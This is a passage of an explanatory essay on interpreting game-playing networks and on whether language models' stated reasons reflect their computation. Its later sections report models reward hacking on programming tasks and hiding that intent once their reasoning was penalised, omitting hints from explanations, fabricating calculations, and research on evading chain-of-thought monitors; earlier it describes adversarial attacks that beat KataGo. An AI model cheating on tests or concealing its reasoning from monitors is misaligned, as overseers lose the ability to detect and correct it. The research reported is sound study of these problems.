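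The weights between these channels carry out a simple method for finding paths. The network marks the first steps of possible paths next to boxes and targets, then extends each path square by square, turning only when it cannot go straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

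Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's weights. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, they removed the connections that let one route suppress the other, and both stayed active. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where paths are short. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle. The main elements of the account also appeared in four more networks trained separately. These tests make it very likely that the account is faithful, though they do not show whether it would help a person play.

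Even here the description is incomplete. The researchers could not find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels, and the description leaves out small differences between weights that decide some ties. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, not because it compares lengths, even though training penalised every step. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

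### One method or many partial rules

These studies suggest two answers to whether a self-taught player has a strategy that someone could describe. The player may have learned a compact method that works in any position, or it may have learned many partial rules, each right most of the time, whose combined strengths decide the move.

Sokoban supports the first answer. A box moves the same way on every square, so the same few weights can extend a path anywhere on the board. Leela partly works this way too. The same attention head passes information back from later moves in many different positions, and Cruz found similar mechanisms for nearer and more distant moves.

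On the whole, though, the evidence from chess favours the second answer. The network's preferred move changes repeatedly from layer to layer, a preference for safe moves can outweigh a mate the network has found, and a pawn seemingly irrelevant to the mate can tip the decision. This resembles Shannon's view of chess principles as statistical rules with exceptions. A full account of the network's rules would have to include thousands of features and, because the rules conflict, how strong each one is in each kind of position. Look-ahead seems to be one of these influences rather than a procedure that controls the others.

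The full AlphaZero program combines a tree search with a neural network. The search can be described in one formula and a paragraph of explanation, but most of the program's chess knowledge is in the network. A student who learned only the formula would know how AlphaZero searches but not which moves to consider.

A short description of good chess may still be possible. Nim has a rule that fits in one sentence, and the networks that Zhou and Riis trained on the game failed to find it, so a complicated set of partial rules inside a network may come from how it learned rather than from the game. An idea can also be useful without being a complete strategy. Researchers have taught grandmasters a few of AlphaZero's concepts and have tried to write down a chess program's strategy in words.

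### The encircled groups that Go programs misjudge

People who watch a strong program tend to describe its play in their own terms. They might say that a Go program knows when a group of stones is safe. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it, so beginners soon learn to judge which groups can survive. It seemed beyond doubt that programs that beat professionals had mastered this long ago.

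In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker is a poor player that loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games in which KataGo used enough search to be far stronger than any human. With ten million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

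One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat anybody.

KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the updated program never lost to the original attacker. But a retrained attacker beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. The researchers also tried their own defence, training an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. A new attacker that used less than 5% of the defender's computing power then won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 steps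 per move. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer did not help either. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring that look similar to a person.

Tseng and colleagues may overstate slightly when they conclude that these programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs easily learn. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in a position with a ring and in a nearly identical one where a single stone broke the ring, and found clear differences in a few channels. So the network responds to rings but evaluates them incorrectly.

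KataGo's judgments of whether a group is safe match the human concept in nearly every normal game. A probe fitted to such games would probably have found that concept in the network, because large rings hardly ever occur in them. But a person who knows the capture rule can count the empty points around a ring as easily as around a line, and a novice can learn to defend against the trick from a brief explanation. KataGo trained on many examples of the trick and still lost to slightly different rings, which suggests that it had learned to handle particular shapes and not the general rule.

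## Passing a machine's chess strategy on to people, 2019 to 2026

People began learning from AlphaZero's games before researchers had learned much by examining its network. In 2019 the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, another strong player, published *Game Changer*, a book about how the program plays. They looked for recurring habits in its games and described them in words. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) mentions one of these habits, advancing the pawns at the edges of the board with moves such as a4 and h4.

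A club player can try this in their next game. But AlphaZero supplied only moves and numbers, so Sadler and Regan had to work out for themselves what the edge pawns were for. Their reasons may be good even if something else caused the network to choose these moves.

The best evidence that people improve by studying such programs comes from Go. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players that also summarises Go research, the quality of people's Go moves was fairly stable until a free program of this type came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a total gain of two points within two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. The program therefore probably caused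 the improvement, though the soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

Some of the improvement probably comes from copying. Researchers have replayed 300 years of human games and compared each move with the choice of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often the human and program moves match. A player can memorise an opening move without knowing what it is for. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites a study that found better moves and much more innovation in human openings between 2018 and 2021. Players may have been inventing their own ideas, or copying moves from programs that were new to people.

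In all of these cases, players studied the program's moves, continuations and estimates and drew their own conclusions without any explanation from the program, as backgammon experts had done with TD-Gammon.

### Searching for ideas that people lack

McGrath and colleagues had searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people already knew. Schut and colleagues were looking for ones that were new to people, so they could not start with a name or a definition.

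The researchers assumed that the network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. A direction is a list of weights, one for each activation, and the weighted sum of the activations is higher when the concept applies. To find a direction, they took a position and two continuations from AlphaZero's tree search, the one it selected and a worse one. They then looked for weights that made the sum higher along the better continuation. Many lists of weights can meet this requirement, so they looked for the sparsest, which uses the fewest activations.

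A toy example with three activations shows how this works. The table gives their values after the first and second moves of each line.

| Position | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1, better line | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After move 1, worse line | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After move 2, better line | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| After move 2, worse line | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the weighted sum has to be at least 1 higher in the better line after each of the two moves. Activation 1 is 2 higher each time, so a weight of 0.5 is enough. Activations 2 and 3 are each higher after one move and lower after the other, and no combination of them meets the requirement without activation 1. The sparsest solution with the smallest weights is therefore (0.5, 0, 0).

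A real network has thousands of activations, and some of them will differ between two lines by chance. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to another network. They collected positions in which the concept was strongly present. They trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero to imitate the full version's moves in some of these positions, then checked whether this student also chose the full version's moves in the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

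They then removed concepts that human games already contain. They ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, extracted the main patterns in the activations from each set, and checked which patterns better reproduced the concept's direction. They dropped the concept if the patterns from human games did as well as those from AlphaZero's. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests. A concept that passes is rare in human games, but some players may still know it.

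### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues turned positions that strongly showed a concept into puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters first tried to solve some puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on the same concepts, and finally tried new puzzles. They had to explain their moves, and the researchers counted a right move with wrong reasoning as a wrong answer.

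| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean the players solved five, three, two and one more puzzles than before. If studying had no effect and each player was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve about one time in 16.

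The study had no control group of grandmasters who took both tests without studying AlphaZero's solutions in between, or who studied solutions to unrelated puzzles instead. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to this kind of puzzle. They may also have learned to expect AlphaZero's style in general without learning the particular concept. A comparison with random positions, which was made for the student networks but not for the grandmasters, could have separated these last two explanations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) conclude in the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, that "machine-guided discovery and teaching is possible at the highest human level". The scores are encouraging evidence of teaching, but weak evidence that the grandmasters learned the specific concepts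 the method had found.

In one of the paper's examples, AlphaZero's solution includes Qc1, a queen move to c1 that neither captures a piece nor gives check. AlphaZero does not state the move's purpose, so a grandmaster must work it out from the moves that follow, and so must whoever marks the grandmaster's reasoning. Two experts could agree about what Qc1 achieves and still be wrong about why the network chose it.

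The method can find a concept only if the network stores it as a direction, and it does not show whether people have words for what it finds. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65% accuracy. The deeper layers may encode concepts people do not have, or they may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

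### Turning a tree of moves into text

The former world champion Viswanathan Anand said in 2026 that people can still disagree with chess programs, but "we have lost the ability to explain why". Cui and colleagues, who quote this remark, tried to produce explanations with language models.

For each puzzle, Stockfish supplied the player's best move, the opponent's three strongest replies, the best answer to each reply, and so on to the end of the puzzle. A language model turned this tree of moves into a short description, and a player then tried to solve the puzzle with the description at hand.

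In one puzzle, a white rook on d6 is giving check, and Black's only legal capture is to take it with the king. OpenAI's o3 recommended this capture in its description and covered three replies. If White takes Black's queen, a pawn recaptures; if White's bishop takes a knight, Black takes White's queen; and if White gives check with a knight, a rook captures the knight. When o3 wrote a description from the names of the puzzle's themes, without the tree, it recommended an illegal capture with the queen.

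To score a player, Stockfish evaluates the final position in hundredths of a pawn, c, and a formula converts this into an estimated chance of winning:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

A level position scores 0.50, a lead of one pawn 0.59, and a lead of five pawns 0.86.

A description that covers only the expected line can look better than it is. Cui and colleagues give the example of a noughts-and-crosses player who wins or blocks if possible and otherwise takes the centre, then a corner, then a side. This player draws against an opponent who starts in the centre but can lose to one who starts in a corner. After the player takes the centre, the opponent takes the opposite corner, the player takes a third corner, and the opponent blocks in the fourth, which creates two threats at once. To catch such weaknesses in chess, they try three replies at each of the opponent's turns and continue with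 the one the player answers worst.

The table shows how o3 scored as the player on 100 puzzles.

| Help given to o3 | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.622 |
| Names of the puzzle's themes | 0.611 |
| Text that o3 wrote from the tree | 0.813 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 |
| Best moves throughout, for comparison | 0.877 |

The text closed three quarters of the gap between playing without help and playing perfectly. After o3 criticised and rewrote its descriptions for up to three rounds, they worked as well as the tree. Descriptions from a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, helped o3 nearly as much (0.795) as o3's own first drafts, so the benefit did not depend on o3 reading its own writing. But when the weaker model revised its descriptions, the score fell to 0.678.

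Theme names such as "fork" did not help o3, because a player who knows that a puzzle contains a fork still has to find it. Similarly, Sadler and Regan's advice about edge pawns gives a player a move to consider, but the player still has to judge whether to play it in a given position.

The descriptions are also fairly compact. In a puzzle of three single moves, increasing the number of opposing replies from one to five expands the tree from 3 moves to 11, but only about doubles the length of o3's text. For longer puzzles, the model sometimes leaves out whole branches to save space. However, each description covers only one puzzle. The concepts that Schut and colleagues found apply to many positions, but nobody has put them into words and tested whether the words help other players.

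A description can score highly and still contain errors. In the puzzle with the check, o3's description had a knight on d6 instead of a rook, but this did no harm because the recommended capture was still correct. The score also depends on the player. In Chinese chess, o3 scored only 0.453 out of a possible 0.651 even when given the tree. Cui and colleagues suspect that it treated the tree as a hint and relied partly on its own poor judgement.

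### Descriptions for human players

Cui and colleagues also tested 30 university students on 30 puzzles from a children's book of chess tactics. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description by o3. Perfect play would have scored 0.722.

| Opponent's replies | No help | Book's solution | o3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reply only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
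| Worst of three replies | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |

Both kinds of text helped. The students did slightly better with o3's text when the opponent played the expected replies, and slightly better with the book's solution when the opponent could deviate. These differences are small compared with the spread between students, so they do not show convincingly that either text is better for people. The o3 player, by contrast, did better with o3's text on both measures, so a language model can be a misleading substitute for a human reader.

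The book's solutions are much shorter. In one, White temporarily sacrifices the queen on d5 because, after Black takes it, a knight on c7 attacks Black's king and queen at once. The o3 version gives the same moves and covers other replies, but it wrongly describes White's queen as capturing a pawn on d5 instead of a knight. One student noticed errors of this kind in some of the descriptions.

The students could read the text while solving the puzzle it described, so the experiment tested whether they could follow instructions. It did not show whether they had learned anything they could use in other positions. The grandmasters' final puzzles did test this, as does Michie's ultra-strong criterion for machine learning.

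### A chess network with a language model attached

In Cui and colleagues' experiments, Stockfish chose the moves and a separate language model described them without access to Stockfish's internals. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected the chess engine and the language model more closely in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. Their model, QUEEN, joins a Leela chess network to a small language model with about three billion weights.

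The researchers inserted 16 new layers between the language model's existing ones, which let it use Leela's activations for each square as it writes. Leela's early layers feed into early layers of the language model, and Leela's later layers feed into later ones.

At first the language model could not interpret Leela's activations. The researchers trained the connecting layers on questions whose answers a program can check, such as which pieces stand on a particular file or which pieces can give check. Later questions were about the position after up to eight more moves. On new questions of the four main types, the model's accuracy ranged from 96% to almost 100%.

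To teach QUEEN to write explanations, the researchers used 8,602 examples written by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, after removing those that recommended illegal moves or serious mistakes. At this stage, QUEEN's estimated rating was 1782. They then repeated the following procedure seven times. QUEEN suggested three moves in a position and explained the position after each one. Another language model combined these into one explanation of the original position. If Stockfish rated the main line in the combined explanation below the one QUEEN had first given, the researchers discarded the explanation. Otherwise, they trained QUEEN to produce it directly. AlphaZero improves similarly, by training its network to predict the results of its own search.

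Over the seven rounds, the rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and finally 2697. Bhaskar and colleagues estimated ratings from 32 games, so the drop in the fifth round may have been due to chance. The final rating is close to 2730, the median grandmaster's rating in fast games on Lichess. GPT-5.6-Sol, which wrote the first examples, was rated at 2071.

### Whether QUEEN gives the network's reasons

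Bhaskar and colleagues judge explanations by accuracy, substantiation and coherence. They measure accuracy by playing strength, and substantiation by whether the line of play QUEEN predicts is free of serious mistakes. The line was free of them in 68.8% of 1,000 tactical puzzles and 66.6% of 1,000 positions from ordinary games.

GPT-5.6-Sol graded the text's coherence from 1 to 5, where a 3 means that an explanation is generally correct but has serious errors. QUEEN scored 3.51 for the variations it discussed and 4.45 for fluency, but only 2.76 for its use of chess ideas. In one sample, it wrote that a black knight on f8 was still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. Bhaskar and colleagues think such errors remain because the training procedure checks moves and evaluations but cannot teach the model to describe ideas it has never seen.

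All three measures compare the text with the chess position or with Stockfish's analysis. A coach who had never looked inside a neural network could score highly on all of them. They therefore test whether QUEEN's justifications are good, but not whether they describe what caused its choice.

The researchers also trained a version that received a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's activations. It chose an acceptable first move in only 9.7% of the tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9% for QUEEN at the same stage, so QUEEN clearly gets much of its skill from Leela. But QUEEN could use Leela's activations to find a good move and still give reasons that have little to do with them.

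Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to rule out that QUEEN copies Leela's preferred move and adds a reason afterwards. They tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, and it chose a different move from Leela in 538, which is good evidence against simple copying. However, QUEEN's explanations in those 538 positions could not have been Leela's reasons for playing the moves, because Leela preferred others.

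The text could still describe QUEEN's own reasons, but QUEEN's training gives grounds for doubt. Suppose QUEEN rates the positions after its three suggested moves at −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns for the opponent. The model that combines the explanations must recommend the first move, because it leaves the opponent worst off, even if the written analysis sounds more favourable to another move. QUEEN thus learns from explanations in which the move is chosen by comparing the ratings, before the other model writes the combined argument. That argument draws on analysis of the resulting positions, so it may well include the reasons for the ratings, but nothing in the procedure checks this.

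In the sample with the misplaced knight, QUEEN describes the position in general terms, names Qc2 as the best move, and then explains what is wrong with two alternatives. Those explanations cannot have caused the choice, because QUEEN wrote them after naming the move. The same considerations may have influenced its activations earlier, but the text alone cannot show that.

The chess vocabulary came from outside Leela as well. A second version of QUEEN used sentences built from templates instead of GPT-5.6-Sol's examples. The sentences described changes in material, king safety and other features that Stockfish's older, handwritten scoring rules measure. After three rounds, this version reached 2497, compared with 2346 for the original. QUEEN can therefore become strong with reasons from either source, so its strength is little evidence that those reasons are Leela's.

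### Different meanings of "faithful"

Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if a player can use it to recover the engine's moves. *GameCommBench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead calls commentary faithful if the game supports its claims and the logical links between them. The study splits AI-written commentary on chess, Go, football, basketball and a video game into individual claims, then uses a language model to check the claims and links. In a sample covering six models, an average of 36% passed. This test would catch o3's mistake about the rook, which did not affect o3's score in Cui and colleagues' experiment. But an explanation could pass both tests without naming the cause of the program's choice.

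There is some evidence that a chess network's activations contain useful information that a short text leaves out. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a language model to consult the chess network Leela on six chess tasks, such as writing commentary and predicting human moves. One received Leela's assessment as text, and the other received the same text plus a compressed form of Leela's activations. The second did better on all six tasks, and its lead grew during training. Harini S I and colleagues conclude that putting a network's knowledge into words loses information. However, their text was mostly a list of Leela's top moves with probabilities and values, so a better description might preserve more.

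A more direct test of QUEEN's explanations would be to change Leela's activations and see whether the text changes to match. Lin and colleagues did the first part when they made a Leela network treat a pawn on h7 as though a rook defended it, and the network became less likely to capture that pawn with mate. If someone made the same change inside QUEEN, a faithful explanation would have to give the rook's defence as a reason for rejecting the capture, even though no rook on the board defends the pawn. Zheng and colleagues' test would mark that explanation as false, because the test compares the text with the board, not with the network's activations.

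## Language models' stated reasons and their actual causes, 2023 to 2026

QUEEN explains chess moves that depend on a separate chess network. When a user asks an ordinary language model why it gave an answer, the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, so one might expect the explanation to be more reliable.

A language model generates an explanation of its answer the same way it generates any other text, by predicting the next token from the conversation so far, including that answer. It can therefore produce a plausible reason without using any information about how it reached the answer.

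That information may still be available to the model. Language models are transformers, which keep a set of activations for every token, just as Leela's network keeps one for every square. While a model writes its explanation, its attention heads can pass information forward from earlier tokens, including those where it worked out the first answer. Whether the heads pass on anything useful depends on what the model learned in training, and a user cannot tell from the explanation alone.

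### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They traced which components of the network influenced which others as it computed the answer.

When asked for 36 + 59 in one word, the model answered 95. When asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace instead showed two calculations running side by side. One used only the rough size of the numbers, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a total ending in 5.

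The answer has to end in 5 and be close to the rough total of 92. The closest number ending in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, while the next closest, 85, is 7 away. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough total can be off by almost 5 and still be closest to the right answer.

| | Last digit | Tens digit |
|---|---|---|
| Method in the model's reply | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |
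| Method in the trace | 6 and 9 give a total ending in 5 | The total is near 92, so it must be 95 |

The reply is right that the model combines 6 and 9, and the model does seem to have memorised the addition table for single digits. The reply is wrong about the carrying, so it fails as an account of what caused the answer, but it is still a perfectly good justification, and a child could learn to add from it.

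The researchers also found the component for "6 plus 9" active in text that contains no sum. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so adding a volume's number to 1959 gives its year. The component helps the model predict 1995 as the year of volume 36 in a citation. When the researchers replaced it with the component for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses such components to get last digits. The evidence that it never carries a digit is weaker, because the trace captures only part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

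They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations of their own methods in its training text. Its ability to add came from changes to its weights that made its answers more accurate, and no text described the resulting method.

### How far this resembles human confabulation

The people who judged a job applicant in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment seem to have explained their ratings with common beliefs about what impresses people. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly described the method most people would expect. In both cases, an outsider who knew only the question could have given the same explanation.

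The causes of the error may differ between people and language models. Ericsson and Simon blamed many human errors on fading memory and on steps that people had never attended to. A language model's activations for earlier tokens do not fade while it writes, so forgetting cannot explain the reply about carrying. The model had apparently never learned to turn those activations into a description. People who confabulate are also sincere, but the addition experiment did not test whether the model believed anything about its method.

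Reasons that a model gives after answering can also be correct. Lindsey and colleagues told a model about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances" and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Components that represent preeclampsia were active before the model named the condition. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. This change suggests that the reason the model stated did contribute to its original answer.

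Preeclampsia is also what a medical textbook would suggest, so the model may have given the right reason without consulting its own activations. Nisbett and Wilson made the same point about the people who correctly said that a good academic record had raised their opinion of the applicant's intelligence.

In another case, the model proposed asking a breathless patient about chest pain, and gave the danger of a life-threatening heart condition as one reason. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from their trace whether that danger had influenced the choice.

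### Planted hints

Tracing a model's computation takes hours of work even for a short prompt, so most tests of stated reasons use a quicker method. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint is the likely cause, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

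Miles Turpin and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) with GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. One kind of hint was a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always A. One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. With ordinary examples, a model called the sentence plausible, explaining that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. With the always-A examples, it called the sentence implausible, explaining that the phrase was not common in football.

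Turpin and colleagues found that hints in the prompt lowered language models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. They read 426 explanations that supported an answer the hint had suggested, and only one mentioned the hint.

Reasoning models may write thousands of words before answering, whereas earlier models wrote a few sentences. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. Some hints were innocent, such as the user's opinion, while others looked like cheating, such as an answer hidden in the code that would grade the response. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain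 the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also adjusted for answers that change by chance. Suppose they add a hint to 100 four-option questions, and 40 answers move to the hinted option while 10 move to the two remaining options. If chance spreads changes evenly, about 5 answers would have moved to the hinted option without the hint, so the hint caused about 35 of the 40 switches. If the model acknowledges using the hint in 7 explanations, the acknowledgment rate is 7 out of 35, or 20%.

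Researchers can ask a model the same question with and without the hint, as often as they like. This improves on Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair experiment, where the psychologists could not tell which individual students were wrong about their reasons.

The low percentages need careful reading because they come from models released in early 2025 and because using a hint is unusually easy to leave out of a written explanation. A model that copies option C from the user's remark has nothing to work out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint.

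### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

A reason that a model gives after answering cannot have caused the answer, just as QUEEN's criticism of other moves could not have caused the choice it had already named. Reasoning written beforehand can cause the answer, because the network takes in that text when it produces the answer. This earlier reasoning is more like thinking aloud than explaining afterwards, except that the words also feed into the later steps.

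The reasoning steps a model writes before answering don't always have much effect on its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then had the model answer from the altered text. This often changed the answer on some tasks but hardly ever did on others. When the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't relied on those steps.

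Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes cases where a model's written reasoning matched its computation and cases where it did not. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, its activations contained the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If the user suggested a final answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it. For example, if a problem asks for five times the cosine and the user suggests 4, a model can write that the cosine is 0.8 and present 4 as the result of multiplying it by five.

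A model cannot solve every problem without writing down intermediate results. One example is starting with a ten-digit number, halving it if it is even or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, and repeating this 500 times. Nobody knows a general shortcut, and each step needs the result of the previous one. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can complete only a limited number of steps before it outputs a token. If it writes down each result, it can continue from there. The later steps then depend on the written numbers, and changing one halfway through would change the rest. A model can add 36 and 59 without such notes, so if asked to show its working, it could write out the carrying method while getting the answer another way.

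Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an argument on this difference in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). A monitor is a person or, more often, another AI system that checks a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. Its job is to catch serious plans, which does not take an account of every influence on the model. Plans that are hard to carry out should require reasoning that the model has to write down.

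To test this, they reran earlier hint experiments with hints that took several steps to use, and the models wrote those steps out. The models could learn to hide what they were doing, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor.

This is a good reason to keep reading written reasoning despite the results of Turpin and Chen. But some harmful actions take little thought, and a model that has to write down its steps can still leave out its motive. The model could also write out a calculation using words in a way that differs from their ordinary meaning, which would mislead a human reader. Most importantly, the argument weakens as models improve, because they can do more without writing.

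### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when this reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on the tests. The model learned to hide the intention and continued to cheat.

Google ran into the same problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report that gives further details. The run was small and not part of any production model. Hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of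 hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks grew at the same rate as the signs of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and hacks the model discussed openly would have fallen from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the openly discussed hacks would have seen a slight decrease and missed the overall increase.

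In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned hacking stayed about the same throughout training. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although this compares only two runs. Dragan and Popa present the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Before the penalty took effect, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its hacks, while the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment mentioned a much smaller share of the hints they used. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Google could count only detected hacks. The gap may exist because a model often has to work out how to cheat on a task but can simply accept a hint.

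### Models that write out less of their reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that the company did not intend this (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* instead attributed the change to a new technique that had improved the model's performance. OpenAI disputes that report.

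Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that it helps a monitor less in identifying what the model is doing.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines why this happens. The researchers measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning. Models that predicted text better after their initial training also did better on this measure, and some changes to the network's design helped too. A developer can therefore make written reasoning less necessary just by building a better model. The result also means that The Information's explanation is possible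 in principle, but does not show that it is right about Astra.

The researchers also measured controllability, a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding a certain word. A model with good control could keep a revealing step out of its reasoning. Training with rewards and training on text written by other models can both increase this ability. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had greater controllability than any model available in October 2026, but that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not exist yet.

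OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing the steps may still write them, and one that can control its reasoning may have no reason to hide anything. But the argument for relying on monitors assumed that a model would have to write down its reasoning to do a hard task, and as models get better at unwritten reasoning, this is true of fewer tasks. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

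Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had helped write a 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes of this kind. Pachocki told reporters at Astra's release that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor. Lindsey, at Anthropic, cites this trend as a reason to build monitors that read a model's activations directly.

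## Whether a language model can observe its own internal states, 2024 to 2026

Even if models write out less of their reasoning, developers can still ask them about their internal states. But an answer can be plausible without drawing on the model's activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions that a model's description of an internal state must meet to count as introspective.

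| Condition | What it requires | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true. | A model says it carried the 1 when it added two numbers another way. |
| Grounding | If the state were different, the description would change. | A model calls itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to say so. |
| Internality | The state affects the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. | A model writes several sentences about bread, reads them, and concludes that it is preoccupied with bread. |
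| Internal representation | The network registers that it is in the state before describing it. | Researchers push a model towards the word "love", and it writes "I am thinking about love." |

The last answer is true and depends on the model's state. But the model may have begun with "I am thinking about" because that is a natural reply, then written "love" because its state made that word more likely, without any part of the network registering a thought about love. Lindsey had no direct test for this condition and instead asked models whether they noticed an unexpected thought, since being more likely to write "love" does not by itself make a model answer "yes".

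### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment starts with a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a concept such as bread. To find it, the experimenter gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer just before the reply. The experimenter then subtracts the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread", which leaves roughly what is specific to bread.

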